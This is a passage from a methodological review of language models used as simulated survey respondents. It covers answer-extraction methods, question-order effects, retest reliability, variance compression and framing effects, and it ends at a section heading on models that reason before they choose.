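The researcher still has to turn the model's output into one of the survey's options. The simplest method uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible first tokens. For a question about the 2016 American presidential election, the researcher might add up the probabilities of tokens such as "Trump", "Tru" and "Don", and compare the total with the corresponding total for Clinton.

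This goes wrong if the model would have begun its reply with "My answer is". Suppose "My" has a probability of 0.97, the tokens for Clinton 0.02 and those for Trump 0.01. The last two become 67% and 33% when rescaled to add up to 100%. These percentages are misleading because they come from only 3% of the probability and leave out the reply the model was most likely to give.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods of getting survey answers from language models, using 32 million simulated answers from ten open models. The models predicted how real people in American and German surveys had answered political questions, mostly about their vote. Some methods used token probabilities. Others restricted the output to a valid option, had the model generate a percentage for every option, or had it generate text without restrictions and then classify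 that text.

The method used to read a model's answer affected how much that answer depended on the format of the options. The researchers presented the options in full or with letters, and in the original or reverse order. They measured agreement among the four versions with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. For the largest models, kappa was 0.27 when they used first-token probabilities, 0.74 when they restricted the output to a valid option, and 0.76 when they classified free text. For models with one to three billion parameters, kappa was no higher than 0.34 with any method. Much of the instability in studies that use first-token probabilities may therefore come from the method, and the same model could look far steadier if the researcher let it complete an answer.

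A model can give the same answer in every prompt format and still be wrong. One person in the American data was a strong Democrat from California who reported voting for Trump. A model given only this person's basic details will probably answer Clinton in every format. Ahnert and colleagues point out that perfect agreement across formats may be undesirable when the persona contains too little information to determine the answer.

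The best method also depended on the purpose. For predicting individual votes, restricting the output to a valid option was the most accurate in all three election surveys. For matching the spread of answers within groups, such as women or people from one state, having the model state percentages gave the smallest error in three of the four surveys. Having the model reason first did not consistently help. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found much the same when they compared minimal and high reasoning effort in six newer models. Only GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave answers that differed clearly more between effort levels than between repeated runs. High effort made the results more like the human data for three models and less like it for the other three.

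Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, list the model, persona, framing, system prompt, temperature and number of worked examples as choices that studies often leave undisclosed. Their design has 2,592 combinations of such choices. A researcher who tried many of them and reported only the result they liked best could mislead readers without altering any data.

### Question order has to be built in

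In an interview, one question has to come before another. A simulator has no question order unless the researcher creates one, and there are three common ways to present several questions:

- Separate calls put each question in a new prompt, with the persona repeated. Nothing carries over, so there can be no question-order effect.
- A single prompt contains all the questions, and the model answers them in one reply.
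- A running conversation adds one question at a time and keeps the earlier questions and answers in the model's input.

If someone asks a model about communist reporters in one call and American reporters in another, the answers will be the same in either order, apart from random variation, because neither call's context includes the other question. Matching answers would therefore not show that the simulated people are unaffected by question order.

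A single prompt presents the questions in order, but the model's input includes both when it generates the first answer, so the later question can influence the earlier answer. In a telephone interview, a person who hears the communist question first doesn't know that the American one is coming. A single prompt is more like a paper questionnaire, where people can look ahead. The running conversation is the best match for an interview, because the second question enters the input only after the model has answered the first.

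Kreutner and colleagues compared the three methods using an American election survey in which people rated social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Ten models each simulated 7,530 respondents' answers to 16 questions, three times with each method, producing 10.8 million answers in total. In the larger models, individual predictions were about equally accurate with every method. For Llama-3.3-70B, for example, they were off by about 18 points on average.

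The spread of ratings within groups of respondents changed more. The measure was the average distance simulated ratings would have to move to match the real distribution. For Llama-3.3-70B it was 14.7 points with separate calls and 13.6 with a single prompt, an improvement of 8%. The smallest Llama model improved from 27.5 to 18.2, while the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 got worse, from 16.4 to 17.6. Perhaps most models gave more realistic ratings when they could compare the groups they were rating, as the human respondents could. A single prompt was also much faster. Llama-3.3-70B took about an hour and a half to process all the respondents, compared with nine and a half hours for running conversations.

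Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested the newer models GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on their Lithuanian questionnaire. Each model simulated 30 employees with all 68 items in one call, with the items split across three calls (about one instrument each), and with the items split across twelve calls (one subscale each). Using three calls instead of one shifted the subscale scores by 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations on average, depending on the model. The shifts were larger with twelve calls, reaching 1.26 standard deviations for Llama 4 Maverick.

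The study estimates that chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.09 with 100 respondents, which implies roughly 0.16 with 30. Splitting the questionnaire has a larger effect than that, though not by a wide margin in the three-call version. Elsewhere, the study divides effects of this kind by how much the change varies from one simulated person to another, so a small shift that is the same for everyone looks large. If it does so here too, a large figure such as 1.26 doesn't mean that answers moved most of the way along the scale.

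The researchers conclude that splitting the questionnaire made the personas less consistent, and they recommend using a single call. Their experiment shows that the answers changed, but not that they became less like the real employees' answers. The single call may have made answers too consistent. In the main experiment, which used single calls, the models' answers to different subscales were more alike than the employees' were. One suggested reason is that a model keeps answering 4 to positive statements once it has started doing so. Separate calls might reduce this tendency, but the study didn't test this. Kreutner and colleagues provide better evidence for putting questions together, because they compared each method's results with human answers.

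The two experiments show that a simulator's answer depends on which other questions are in its input, so a researcher who wants to study question order must first decide how to combine the questions in one input. Neither experiment compared different orders of the same questions.

### Committing the model to an answer

Kang used a running conversation to test whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with four billion parameters, satisfies the QQ equality. Under this equality, the answers to two questions should disagree equally often whichever question comes first. Ten of the 18 question pairs, including the one about Bill Clinton and Al Gore, came from historical surveys.

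For each pair of questions, the software asked the model the first question and recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It then made two copies of the conversation, entered "yes" as the model's reply in one and "no" in the other, and asked the second question in both. Multiplying the probabilities gives the probability of each pair of answers. For example, if the probability of "yes" to the first question is 0.9, and the probability of "yes" to the second after a first "yes" is 0.8, then the probability of "yes" to both is 0.72. This method also measures the probabilities for the second question after a first answer that the model almost never gives. The software then repeated the procedure with the questions in reverse order.

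For most pairs, the model answered A or B, and a short key in each prompt defined the letters. Kang ran these pairs twice, with the letters swapped the second time. The swap should make no difference, because the key still defines each letter.

The model usually gave almost all of the probability to one answer. Kang called a pair saturated if one answer had a probability above 99% at more than half of the points measured, and 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. For the eight pairs whose original survey year was known, Kang then asked the model to answer as an average American adult would have in that year, and seven were still saturated. Technical faults probably do not explain this, because the model gave almost no probability to anything except the two permitted labels, and sampled answers matched the recorded probabilities in spot checks.

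Swapping the letters often changed the outcome. For Clinton and Gore, the rate of disagreement differed between the question orders by 56 percentage points with one labelling and by 92 points in the opposite direction with the other. Averaging the two labellings gives 18 points, much smaller than either difference. In the Gallup poll, the difference was less than half a point. Four of the 13 pairs that used letters satisfied the equality with one labelling and violated it with the other.

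Averaging over the two labellings can also make the model's answers look like those of a divided public. For one pair, the model answered no to both questions when they came in one order. In the other order, it answered yes to both with an average probability of 39% and no to both with 61%. Kang's figures for each labelling imply that the 39% is an average of about 68% with one labelling and 9% with the other. The order had a large effect on how often the model answered yes, and this pair satisfied the equality only because the two answers never disagreed in either order.

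Kang's results show that a test of question order can pass every technical check and still mostly measure how the model responds to the letters A and B. Kang tested only one small model without reasoning, so the results cannot show how common saturation is.

### Why a probability is not a share of the public

The probability a language model gives to an answer describes how reliably it produces that answer to a particular prompt, and it need not match the share of people who would agree. In the Clinton–Gore poll, 53% of those with an opinion said Clinton was honest when asked about him first. If a model is prompted for the average American's answer to that question, the one best reply is "yes". The model could give that reply 99% of the time even if it would correctly estimate the public's figure at 53%, and it could do the same if the true figure were 90%.

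The extra training that teaches chat models to follow instructions and give useful answers may contribute to the problem. Kang cites evidence that this training reduces the variety of the models' output and can make the probabilities of their answers less accurate, but Kang's experiment can't show whether the training caused the saturation in this model.

Raising the temperature makes the answers more varied but no more informative about the public. With probabilities of 99% and 1%, a temperature of 2 changes the split to about 91% and 9%, and higher temperatures bring it closer to even. The researcher could therefore get almost any split by choosing the temperature. Running the prompt a thousand times at a fixed temperature doesn't help either, because it only estimates the probabilities the model already had.

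Asking the model to state percentages avoids this difficulty, since a reply of "53% yes" can be accurate even if the model gives it every time. A researcher can then check the figure against a survey.

A simulator can also produce a realistic spread of answers when each persona's answer is nearly certain, if the researcher uses many different personas. Suppose 60 of 100 people would say yes, and the prompts describe them well enough for the model to answer correctly for each one. The model could assign "yes" a probability of 99% for each of the 60 and 1% for each of the other 40, and the simulated public would still divide about 60 to 40 because the people differ. But if the personas include only age and gender, the model may answer yes for all 100, and drawing more answers from each prompt would not recover the 40 "no" answers.

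## Repeating the identical question to people and to simulators

A language model that gives the same answer in nearly every run may be more consistent than the person it simulates. To find out, researchers have to ask both the people and the models the same questions twice.

### A thousand people, asked twice

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; thoroughly revised November 2026). In the summer of 2024, 1,052 American adults spent about two hours telling an AI voice interviewer about their lives, work, health and politics. They then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey and a 44-item personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

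For the revised paper, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 answer as each participant, with different amounts of information about the person in the prompt. Prompts that contained a person's survey answers left out the ones the model had to predict. The researchers scored 150 survey questions after dropping 27 that nearly repeated something from the interview. A prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the person's answer in the first round.

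| Basis of the prediction | Matches the person's first answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% |
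| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics improved on predicting the most common answer by only about one point, while the interview and survey answers together improved on it by more than 13.

The 75.2% came from a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, which the researchers trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. That training is possible only when several hundred people have already answered the question. It also helped little without detailed information about the person. A version given only demographics reached 62.2%.

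Exact matches are more likely when a question has few options. People repeated 88% of their answers to yes-or-no questions but only 72% of those on ordered scales. This is one reason the 79.5% match rate is so much higher than the 50% in the 1980 panel, where the interviews were also five months apart.

### Why the results for the games look so different

For personality, Park and colleagues compared scores on five traits, such as extraversion, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Simulators given only demographics were off by 0.65 points on average, the same error as giving everyone the sample average. Simulators given the interview and survey answers were off by 0.47. People's own scores differed by 0.30 between the two rounds.

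Richer information did not help with the economic games, in which players decide how much money to give away, entrust to a stranger or pay into a common pot. How close the simulators seem to come to people depends heavily on the measure:

| Measure for the games | Demographics | Interview and survey | People two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
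| Correlation across the five games, for each person | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Correlation across people, for each game | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The correlation for each person mostly measures whether a simulator can predict which games lead people to choose larger amounts. Suppose people usually give away little in one game and a lot in another. A simulator that predicts those typical amounts for everyone will get a high correlation for most people, even though it can't tell a generous person from a selfish one. The correlation across people measures that second ability, and the simulators showed almost none. The average error doesn't separate the two abilities. Predicting the average choice in each game for everyone gives an error of 0.28, about as low as any simulator's.

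The 0.90 for people is also high largely because of how the study averages correlations. It first applies Fisher's z-transformation, which stretches out values close to 1. A perfect correlation would become infinite, so the study replaces it with 0.999999, which becomes 7.25, while 0.90 becomes only 1.47. About 12% of participants gave identical answers in both rounds. If each of them counts as a perfect correlation, the average transformed value for everyone else is (1.47 − 0.12 × 7.25)/0.88 ≈ 0.68, which converts back to a correlation of about 0.59. If so, most people were far less consistent in the games than 0.90 suggests, which fits better with the 0.44.

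### Running the simulators again

Park and colleagues ran two kinds of simulator a second time with identical settings for 200 of the participants. The table compares the simulators with those 200 people.

| Measure | Interview simulator, two runs | Interview and survey simulator, two runs | People, two weeks apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions: same answer | 96% | 95% | 80% |
| Personality items: same answer | 92% | 91% | 58% |
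| Economic games: same choice | 89% | 87% | 53% |
| Personality traits: correlation across people | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Economic games: correlation across people | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.44 |

People repeated only 58% of their answers to single personality items, but their trait scores, which average about nine items each, were much steadier.

The simulators' high agreement between runs doesn't show that they were accurate. The simulator given both the interview and survey answers failed to match about 27% of these people's survey answers but changed only 5% of its own answers between runs, so at least 22% of its answers were the same mismatch both times. Taking the most common answer from a hundred runs would correct few of these mismatches.

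The two kinds of repetition are also not equivalent. In the two weeks between answers, the people had new experiences, read the news and changed mood, while the simulator's prompt stayed exactly the same. The closest human equivalent would be to ask someone again a moment later with their memory of the first answer erased. The gap between 95% and 80% is therefore a poor measure of how firmly a simulator "holds" an opinion, but it does show that two rounds of simulated answers collected this way will lack the instability of real people's answers.

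GPT-4o, an older model, was much less consistent. With the interview in its prompt, it gave the same answer twice to 79% of the survey questions, close to the 81% for the 100 people it was simulating. It was also less accurate, matching 65.6% of people's answers, compared with 69.4% for Opus 5.5. GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning on every option before it answered, which may have added to the variation. The similar rates don't show that GPT-4o changed its answers on the same questions as people did. A researcher can make a simulator less consistent just by raising the temperature, so an overall rate close to the human one is weak evidence of a good simulation.

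### A similar percentage with a different meaning

Participants in the public data set *Twin-2K-500* (2025) also answered a set of questions again in a later wave, and their average accuracy over 17 tasks was 81.72%. The scoring was more lenient than in the study by Park and colleagues, so the similar figure there (79.5%) is not directly comparable. An answer loses points in proportion to how far it moves along the scale, so someone who moves from 4 to 5 on a five-point scale scores 75% instead of zero. Two random answers on such a scale would score 60% on average, compared with 20% if only exact matches counted.

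Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, simulated the same people with several newer models. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, so the best models roughly matched the 71.72% accuracy of the data set's original simulators. But on single questions, the correlations across people between simulated and real answers were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than a random baseline. As in the economic games, a simulator can get close to most people's answers by giving typical answers.

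Zhang and Ma also found that the models tended to guess too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones. Some of this error is unavoidable because people's answers vary from moment to moment. An unusually high answer is probably high partly by chance, so even a perfect estimate of that person's usual answer will tend to be too low. If 20% of the variance in people's answers is momentary noise, a graph of errors (prediction minus answer) against answers would have a slope of −0.2 for a perfect predictor of usual answers and −1 for a predictor that gives everyone the same answer. A negative slope is therefore a sign of a poor simulator only when it is steeper than this noise would produce.

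### Why simulated answers vary too little

The same reasoning applies to variance compression, the tendency of simulated people to differ from one another less than real people do. Park and colleagues measured it by the standard deviation of answers on ordered scales. With only demographics in the prompt, the simulated people's standard deviation was 0.70 times that of real people, so their variance was about half as large. With the interview and survey answers, the ratio of standard deviations rose to 0.87.

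Other studies found the same tendency. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) simulated residents of the Baltimore area and registered predictions for 22 new questions before the survey took place. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variance of the simulated answers averaged 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the people who later took the survey. In *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion*, Aaron Smith (2026) of the Pew Research Center reported that synthetic respondents made some answers look nearly universal. In one of Zhang and Ma's tasks, always betting on the more likely outcome gave the best chance of winning. Every model chose that strategy, but only 30% of people did.

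A simulator that gives its best guess for each person can be expected to compress the spread of answers. If each of 100 people has an 80% chance of saying yes, about 80 of them will say yes in a survey. The most accurate guess for each person is yes, which will be right 80% of the time, but guessing yes for everyone produces a public with no disagreement. A simulator that instead said yes at random 80% of the time would produce a realistic split but match each person's answer only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

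Conventional statistical models narrow the spread of answers in the same way. Park and colleagues trained decision trees to predict each answer from a person's demographics and other survey answers, and the predictions had 0.85 times the human spread. The best-informed simulators' ratio of 0.87 is therefore about what any method of guessing people's most likely answers would produce. The demographic simulators' ratio of 0.70 also reflects how little information they had about each person.

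However, a simulator can produce a realistic spread without capturing the differences between people, because random variation can widen the spread even when information about people is missing. Given only demographics, GPT-4o produced answers with 0.94 times the human spread, but they were less accurate than those of Opus 5.5.

Too little spread also inflates experimental effects, because researchers usually report them in standard deviations. In the five experiments the participants took part in, the best-informed simulators overstated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. On a logarithmic scale, the smaller spread accounts for a little over a third of this exaggeration, and larger differences between the groups account for the rest.

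Asking the model for probabilities recovers some of the missing uncertainty. When Park and colleagues had it state how likely each answer was for 200 of the people, the probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers it rated 70% likely came up about 70% of the time. On a standard score for probability forecasts, the model did 28% better with the interview and survey answers than a forecast that used the sample's overall percentages for everyone, and 3% better with demographics alone. Researchers could draw answers from such probabilities to simulate a more varied population, and keep the single best guess for predicting individuals.

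### Why the retest figure is not a strict ceiling

A simulator could score higher than the 79.5% from the retest. A retest compares two answers that each contain some chance variation, while a simulator that always gives its best guess adds none. For example, a person who says yes 80% of the time repeats their own answer 68% of the time, but a simulator that always says yes matches them 80% of the time.

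The same is true with any number of options. If a person gives the possible answers with probabilities p1, p2 and so on, and answers independently each time, their chance of giving the same answer twice is p1² + p2² + …, which cannot exceed the largest of the probabilities. That largest probability is the success rate of always guessing their most likely answer.

The best possible accuracy in predicting people's answers can exceed their retest agreement by an amount that depends on how the instability is distributed, which a retest alone can't show. For yes-or-no questions with 80% retest agreement, the best possible accuracy is between 80% and about 89%. It is 80% if 60% of the answers never change and the rest are coin flips, and about 89% if everyone gives their usual answer to each question about 89% of the time.

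A few simulators exceeded the retest figure on single questions. In Park and colleagues' study, GPT-4o matched 83% of people's answers on whether they had a supervisor at work, while people repeated their own answers about 79% of the time. Someone between jobs may be unsure how to answer, but the interview could make one answer the better guess.

A simulator can also benefit from information about how a person was answering on the day of the survey. The survey answers in the prompts came from the same session as the answers being predicted, so they could reflect the person's mood or how carefully the person was reading. When Park and colleagues scored the predictions against the second round instead, the accuracy of the best-informed simulators fell from 72.8% to 70.7%. The accuracy of the demographic simulators, which had no such information, stayed at about 60%. Roughly two points of the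 72.8% may therefore come from information specific to that day.

In other ways, the retest figure may be too high a standard. People may remember an answer for two weeks and repeat it, even if they first chose it almost at random, and no outside predictor could know that first choice. Park and colleagues compared their two-week retest correlations with reliability estimates for the same survey questions from interviews two years apart. The two-week correlations were higher for 108 of 131 questions, averaging 0.81 against 0.73, and Park and colleagues suggest that memory may be part of the reason.

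The people who completed the retest may also have been unusually consistent. Of the 1,458 participants whom the recruitment firm invited back, 406 did not complete the second round. These dropouts had answered fewer comprehension questions about the games correctly, and the best-informed simulators matched 68.3% of their survey answers, compared with 72.8% for the people who returned. The dropouts' retest agreement could not be measured, but if they were less attentive, it would probably have been lower.

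Predictions about groups need a different upper limit on accuracy, because one person's inconsistent answers barely affect an average. Bafna and colleagues split the real respondents into random halves and ranked the 22 questions by their average answer in each half. The two rankings correlated at 0.98, so they contained almost no noise, and the simulators' correlation of 0.71 with the human ranking reflected real errors. When the researchers ranked the questions by how far conservatives and liberals differed, the two halves correlated at only 0.35. That much noise would make it hard for any simulator to do well, but the simulators' correlation of 0.08 was still poor.

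### Correcting for people's inconsistency

The simplest correction divides a simulator's accuracy by people's retest agreement. For the best-informed simulators, this gives 72.8/79.5, or 92%. The 2024 version of the study, which used GPT-4o, became known for its score of 85% on this measure. Both scores sound more impressive than they are, because predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 59.3/79.5, or 75%.

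A better measure is the share of the gap between that baseline and the retest figure that a simulator closes. A simulator given the interview and survey answers closes (72.8 − 59.3)/(79.5 − 59.3), or about two-thirds. One given demographics closes about 5%, although dividing its score by the retest figure would give 76%.

Correlations have a correction with a clearer meaning. Noise in either set of answers weakens the correlation between them, and Charles Spearman showed how to estimate what it would be without the noise:

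corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of people × reliability of simulator)

For questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between the best-informed simulators and people. Reliability, the correlation between two rounds of people's answers or two runs of the simulators, was 0.76 for people and about 0.98 for the simulators. Correcting for reliability gives a correlation of 0.64/√(0.76 × 0.98) ≈ 0.74. For yes-or-no questions, the correction raises the correlation from 0.76 to 0.82.

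The formula also gives the highest correlation a simulator could reach before correction. A noiseless simulator that predicted everyone's lasting position perfectly would correlate with their answers at √0.76, or 0.87. So here too, a simulator could exceed the 0.76 correlation between people's own two answers.

Correcting for a simulator's own noise can hide a practical weakness. Given only the interview, GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.51 on ordered questions and Opus 5.5 had 0.57. After correction, they were almost equal at 0.65 and 0.66, because the formula raises the correlation more when a simulator's answers are less consistent, as GPT-4o's were. Someone who ran each simulator once would still get worse answers from GPT-4o.

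### What a retest in the same words leaves out

All these corrections treat whatever repeats between the two rounds as the person's real position. But if the wording is the same both times, its influence repeats too. Separating the sources of variation makes this clearer, an approach that Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed as generalizability theory. An answer to a question about defence spending, for example, could have these parts:

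| Part of the answer | What it might reflect |
|---|---|
| Person (P) | This person generally wants more defence spending |
| Occasion (O) | A war has just begun, and support has risen everywhere |
| Context (C) | The question mentions national security, which raises everyone's support |
| Person × occasion (PO) | This person has just read about waste in the Pentagon |
| Person × context (PC) | The mention of security reminds this person of a brother in the army |
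| Occasion × context (OC) | The mention of security has more influence during a war |
| Residual (R) | This person misread an option, or something else happened only once |

If the parts vary independently, the variance of an answer is the sum of theirs:

Var(answer) = P + O + C + PO + PC + OC + R

where each letter now stands for the variance of that part. The residual includes the three-way interaction of person, occasion and context, which a single answer can't separate from other noise.

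When everyone answers the same question in the same words twice, O, C and OC may change the average but not the ranking of people. The correlation between the two rounds is then

(P + PC) / (P + PC + PO + R)

If the second round uses different wording, PC no longer repeats, and the correlation falls to

P / (P + PC + PO + R)

For example, suppose P is 0.60, PC is 0.16, PO is 0.10 and R is 0.14. The retest correlation is then 0.76 (P + PC) when the wording stays the same and 0.60 (P) when it changes. The 0.76 matches the figure for ordered questions in the study by Park and colleagues, but the split into parts is invented. We can't tell from their data how much of the 0.76 is PC.

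The context also changed somewhat between their test and retest. Participants took the first survey right after a two-hour interview about their lives, and the second without one. The survey questions kept the same order, but the study randomised the order of the personality items and of the games. These changes could explain some of the people's inconsistency, whereas the simulators received the same prompt in both runs.

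The loss of agreement is easiest to see in a yes-or-no question with two wordings, A and B. The following 100 people are also invented.

| Group | People | Chance of yes to A | Chance of yes to B | Same answer twice in one wording | Same answer to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always no | 20 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Depends on the wording | 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
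| Undecided | 40 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone | 100 | 60% | 50% | 80% | 70% |

People give the same answer 80% of the time when asked either wording twice, but only 70% of the time when asked one wording and then the other. Suppose a simulator has learned each person's usual answer to wording A and gives it whatever the wording. It matches 80% of answers to A, the same as the retest figure, so it seems perfect, but it matches only 70% of answers to B. Researchers who test it in only one wording can't tell that it ignores the wording.

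Agreement across wordings isn't always lower than agreement within one of them. If wording B makes people much surer of their answer, agreement between A and B can be higher than agreement between two rounds of A. The right comparison is with the average of the agreement in A and the agreement in B. If a person says yes to A with probability p and to B with probability q, the agreement across wordings falls short of that average by exactly

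(p − q)²

In the table, this is 1 for the ten people whose answer depends on the wording and 0 for everyone else, which gives the difference of 10 percentage points.

To measure how much less consistent people's answers are when the wording changes than when it stays the same, researchers need to ask some participants wording A twice, some wording B twice, and others both wordings, with half of that last group getting A first. Even then, people may repeat a remembered answer more readily when they recognise the wording, which would make changes in wording seem to matter more than they do.

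## Whether simulators shift where people shift

A simulator should change its answers when a change in the question changes people's answers, and keep them the same when it doesn't. To check both, researchers need to give people and simulators the same pairs of question versions, including some that are known to change people's answers and some that are known not to. Each pair has four possible results:

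| | Simulators' answers change | Simulators' answers stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| People's answers change | Shared shift | Missed context effect |
| People's answers stay the same | Excess brittleness | Shared stability |

When a change in wording shifts both people's answers and a simulator's, the two match only roughly. Suppose a new wording raises support for a policy among people from 50% to 60%. If simulated support falls from 50% to 40%, it has moved in the wrong direction, and if it rises to 90%, it has moved too far. Even if it rises to 60%, the simulator may have changed the answers of the wrong people.

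Excess brittleness is the change in simulators' answers between versions that leave people's answers the same. It is hard to measure because simulators' answers also vary by chance. If a simulator says yes half the time and a researcher runs each version 50 times, the two percentages will differ by about 8 points on average even if the change in the prompt has no effect. The researcher should also compare two batches of runs with the identical prompt to see how much they differ by chance. Human answers vary by chance too. A split ballot with 50 people in each half would miss a true shift of 20 points about half the time, so it can't show that people's answers stay the same. With 1,000 people in each half, the margin of error for the difference between the halves is about 4 points.

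### Five survey effects in nine models

In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) took opinion questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans and altered them in five ways that earlier research had found to affect people's answers. They also made versions with three kinds of misspelling, which they expected to have no effect on people's answers. This gave 2,578 pairs of questions. Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families answered each version 50 times by giving the letter of an option.

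The table counts the models whose average answer changed significantly, according to the study's full results.

| Change to the question | Expected effect on people | Same direction as people | Opposite direction | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for agreement with a statement | More agreement | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Ask about forbidding instead of allowing | Fewer people forbid than refuse to allow | 1 | 3 | 5 |
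| Reverse the options | Options near the top gain | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Add "don't know" | The middle option loses | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Add or remove a middle option | Without it, more people choose the milder options | 6 | 1 | 2 |

The models' answers shifted as expected in 22 of the 45 cases, and no model's answers did so for all five changes. The forbid/allow asymmetry, one of the most dependable effects in people, appeared in only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

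Misspellings often had larger effects than the changes that matter to people. One version scrambled the letters inside each word, producing text such as "pvarite citziens sluhod be aewolld to piolt derons". On the questions used to test agreement, this scrambling lowered the rate at which GPT-3.5 Turbo chose option A by 29 percentage points, while asking for agreement changed it by only 6. Llama 2's chat models, which had extra training based on people's ratings of their replies, generally reacted more to misspellings than the versions without that training.

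Tjuatja and colleagues conclude that every model reacted to misspellings. But they present little evidence of this for the largest Llama 2 without chat training, the model they consider the most human-like. In the text, they describe reactions in three of the five question sets, but their full results show only one, a 6-point change caused by typing errors in the forbid/allow set.

The study collected no human answers. Its prediction that misspellings would not change people's answers relies on evidence that people can read scrambled words. That evidence doesn't show that their survey answers stay the same, since someone who receives a badly garbled questionnaire may stop taking it seriously.

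Some of the apparent reversals of human behaviour may also come from the letters that label the answers. To measure the forbid/allow effect, the study took the share of B answers to one version and subtracted the share of A answers to the other. A model that always answered A would score −100 points on any question. The three Llama 2 models without chat training scored between −42 and −60, and moved most on the questions where their answers were least varied. A strong preference for the letter A would explain this better than a real reversal of the human effect. The option-order results are also doubtful, because the published formula, read literally, doesn't measure a preference for options near the top.

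Later work with the same questions makes a position effect more plausible. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, found that GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. Some first options may be more popular, so we can't attribute the whole difference to position. Rupprecht and colleagues, using other questions, found that models favoured the last option.

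The study also compared the models' answers to the unaltered questions with those of Pew's respondents. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct matched the respondents about equally well, yet responded very differently to changes in the questions. A researcher who tests a simulator with one wording therefore learns little about how it will respond to another.

### Gains and losses in newer models

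The most thorough recent test of a single framing effect is Chandramouli and Gernand's *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (November 2026). It uses four scenarios modelled on the disease problem, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire. Each scenario puts 600 people, units or hectares, or $600,000, at risk. The safe option saves a third for certain, and the gamble saves either everything or nothing.

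The original scenarios framed the outcomes as gains for the outbreak and the fund, and as losses for the storm and the wildfire. The researchers also wrote a version of each scenario with the same facts in the opposite frame, so that differences between the topics couldn't be mistaken for a framing effect. They randomised which option came first so that a preference for a letter or position couldn't create the gap.

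The models could sometimes read a few "information cards" about the options before choosing. The table shows how often they chose the safe option without cards, and how much the gap between the frames shrank when they could read four.

| Model | Safe option, gains | Safe option, losses | Gap, no cards | Gap, four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 points | 32 points |
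| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 points | 10 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 points | 4 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 points | 66 points |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 points | 6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 points | 7 points |

All six models shifted in the same direction as people. In the large human studies of the disease problem and its variants, the gap between the two framings was about 26 to 29 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap was close to that, and the other five models' gaps were roughly one and a half to three times as large as the human one.

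A model can exaggerate the gap in this way just because its answers are more lopsided than the public's. Suppose people choose the safe option 64.5% of the time in one frame and 35.5% in the other, a gap of 29 points. If a model favors the same option as people in each frame, but with log-odds three times as large, it will choose the safe option 85.7% of the time in the first frame and 14.3% in the second, a gap of 71 points. The simulators in the study by Park and colleagues similarly overstated experimental effects.

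The study's own human comparison is weaker. It had 198 students choose in the four original scenarios, always with the two gain scenarios first. Across all decisions, they chose the safe option 67% of the time for gains and 56% for losses. This 11-point difference could come from the frame, the topics or the order. Students could open up to four cards before deciding. The difference was 19 points among decisions made after opening none or one, but students chose how many to open, and they opened fewer in the later scenarios.

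The effect of the cards on the models is hard to interpret too. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, so they could have pushed a model towards the safe option without making it less sensitive to the frame. The prompt format also changed when cards were available.

The paraphrases provide evidence of brittleness. Chandramouli and Gernand had another model reword each original scenario twice, keeping the numbers and the frame the same. Without cards, the gap varied across the three wordings by between 7 and 50 points, depending on the model. With 60 runs per frame for each wording, chance could explain the 7 points but not the 50. In people, the framing effect has survived much larger changes to the problem, so a model with a 50-point swing is probably more brittle than people are. The students saw none of these paraphrases, though, and only an experiment that gave people the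 same ones could confirm it.

### Models that reason before they choose

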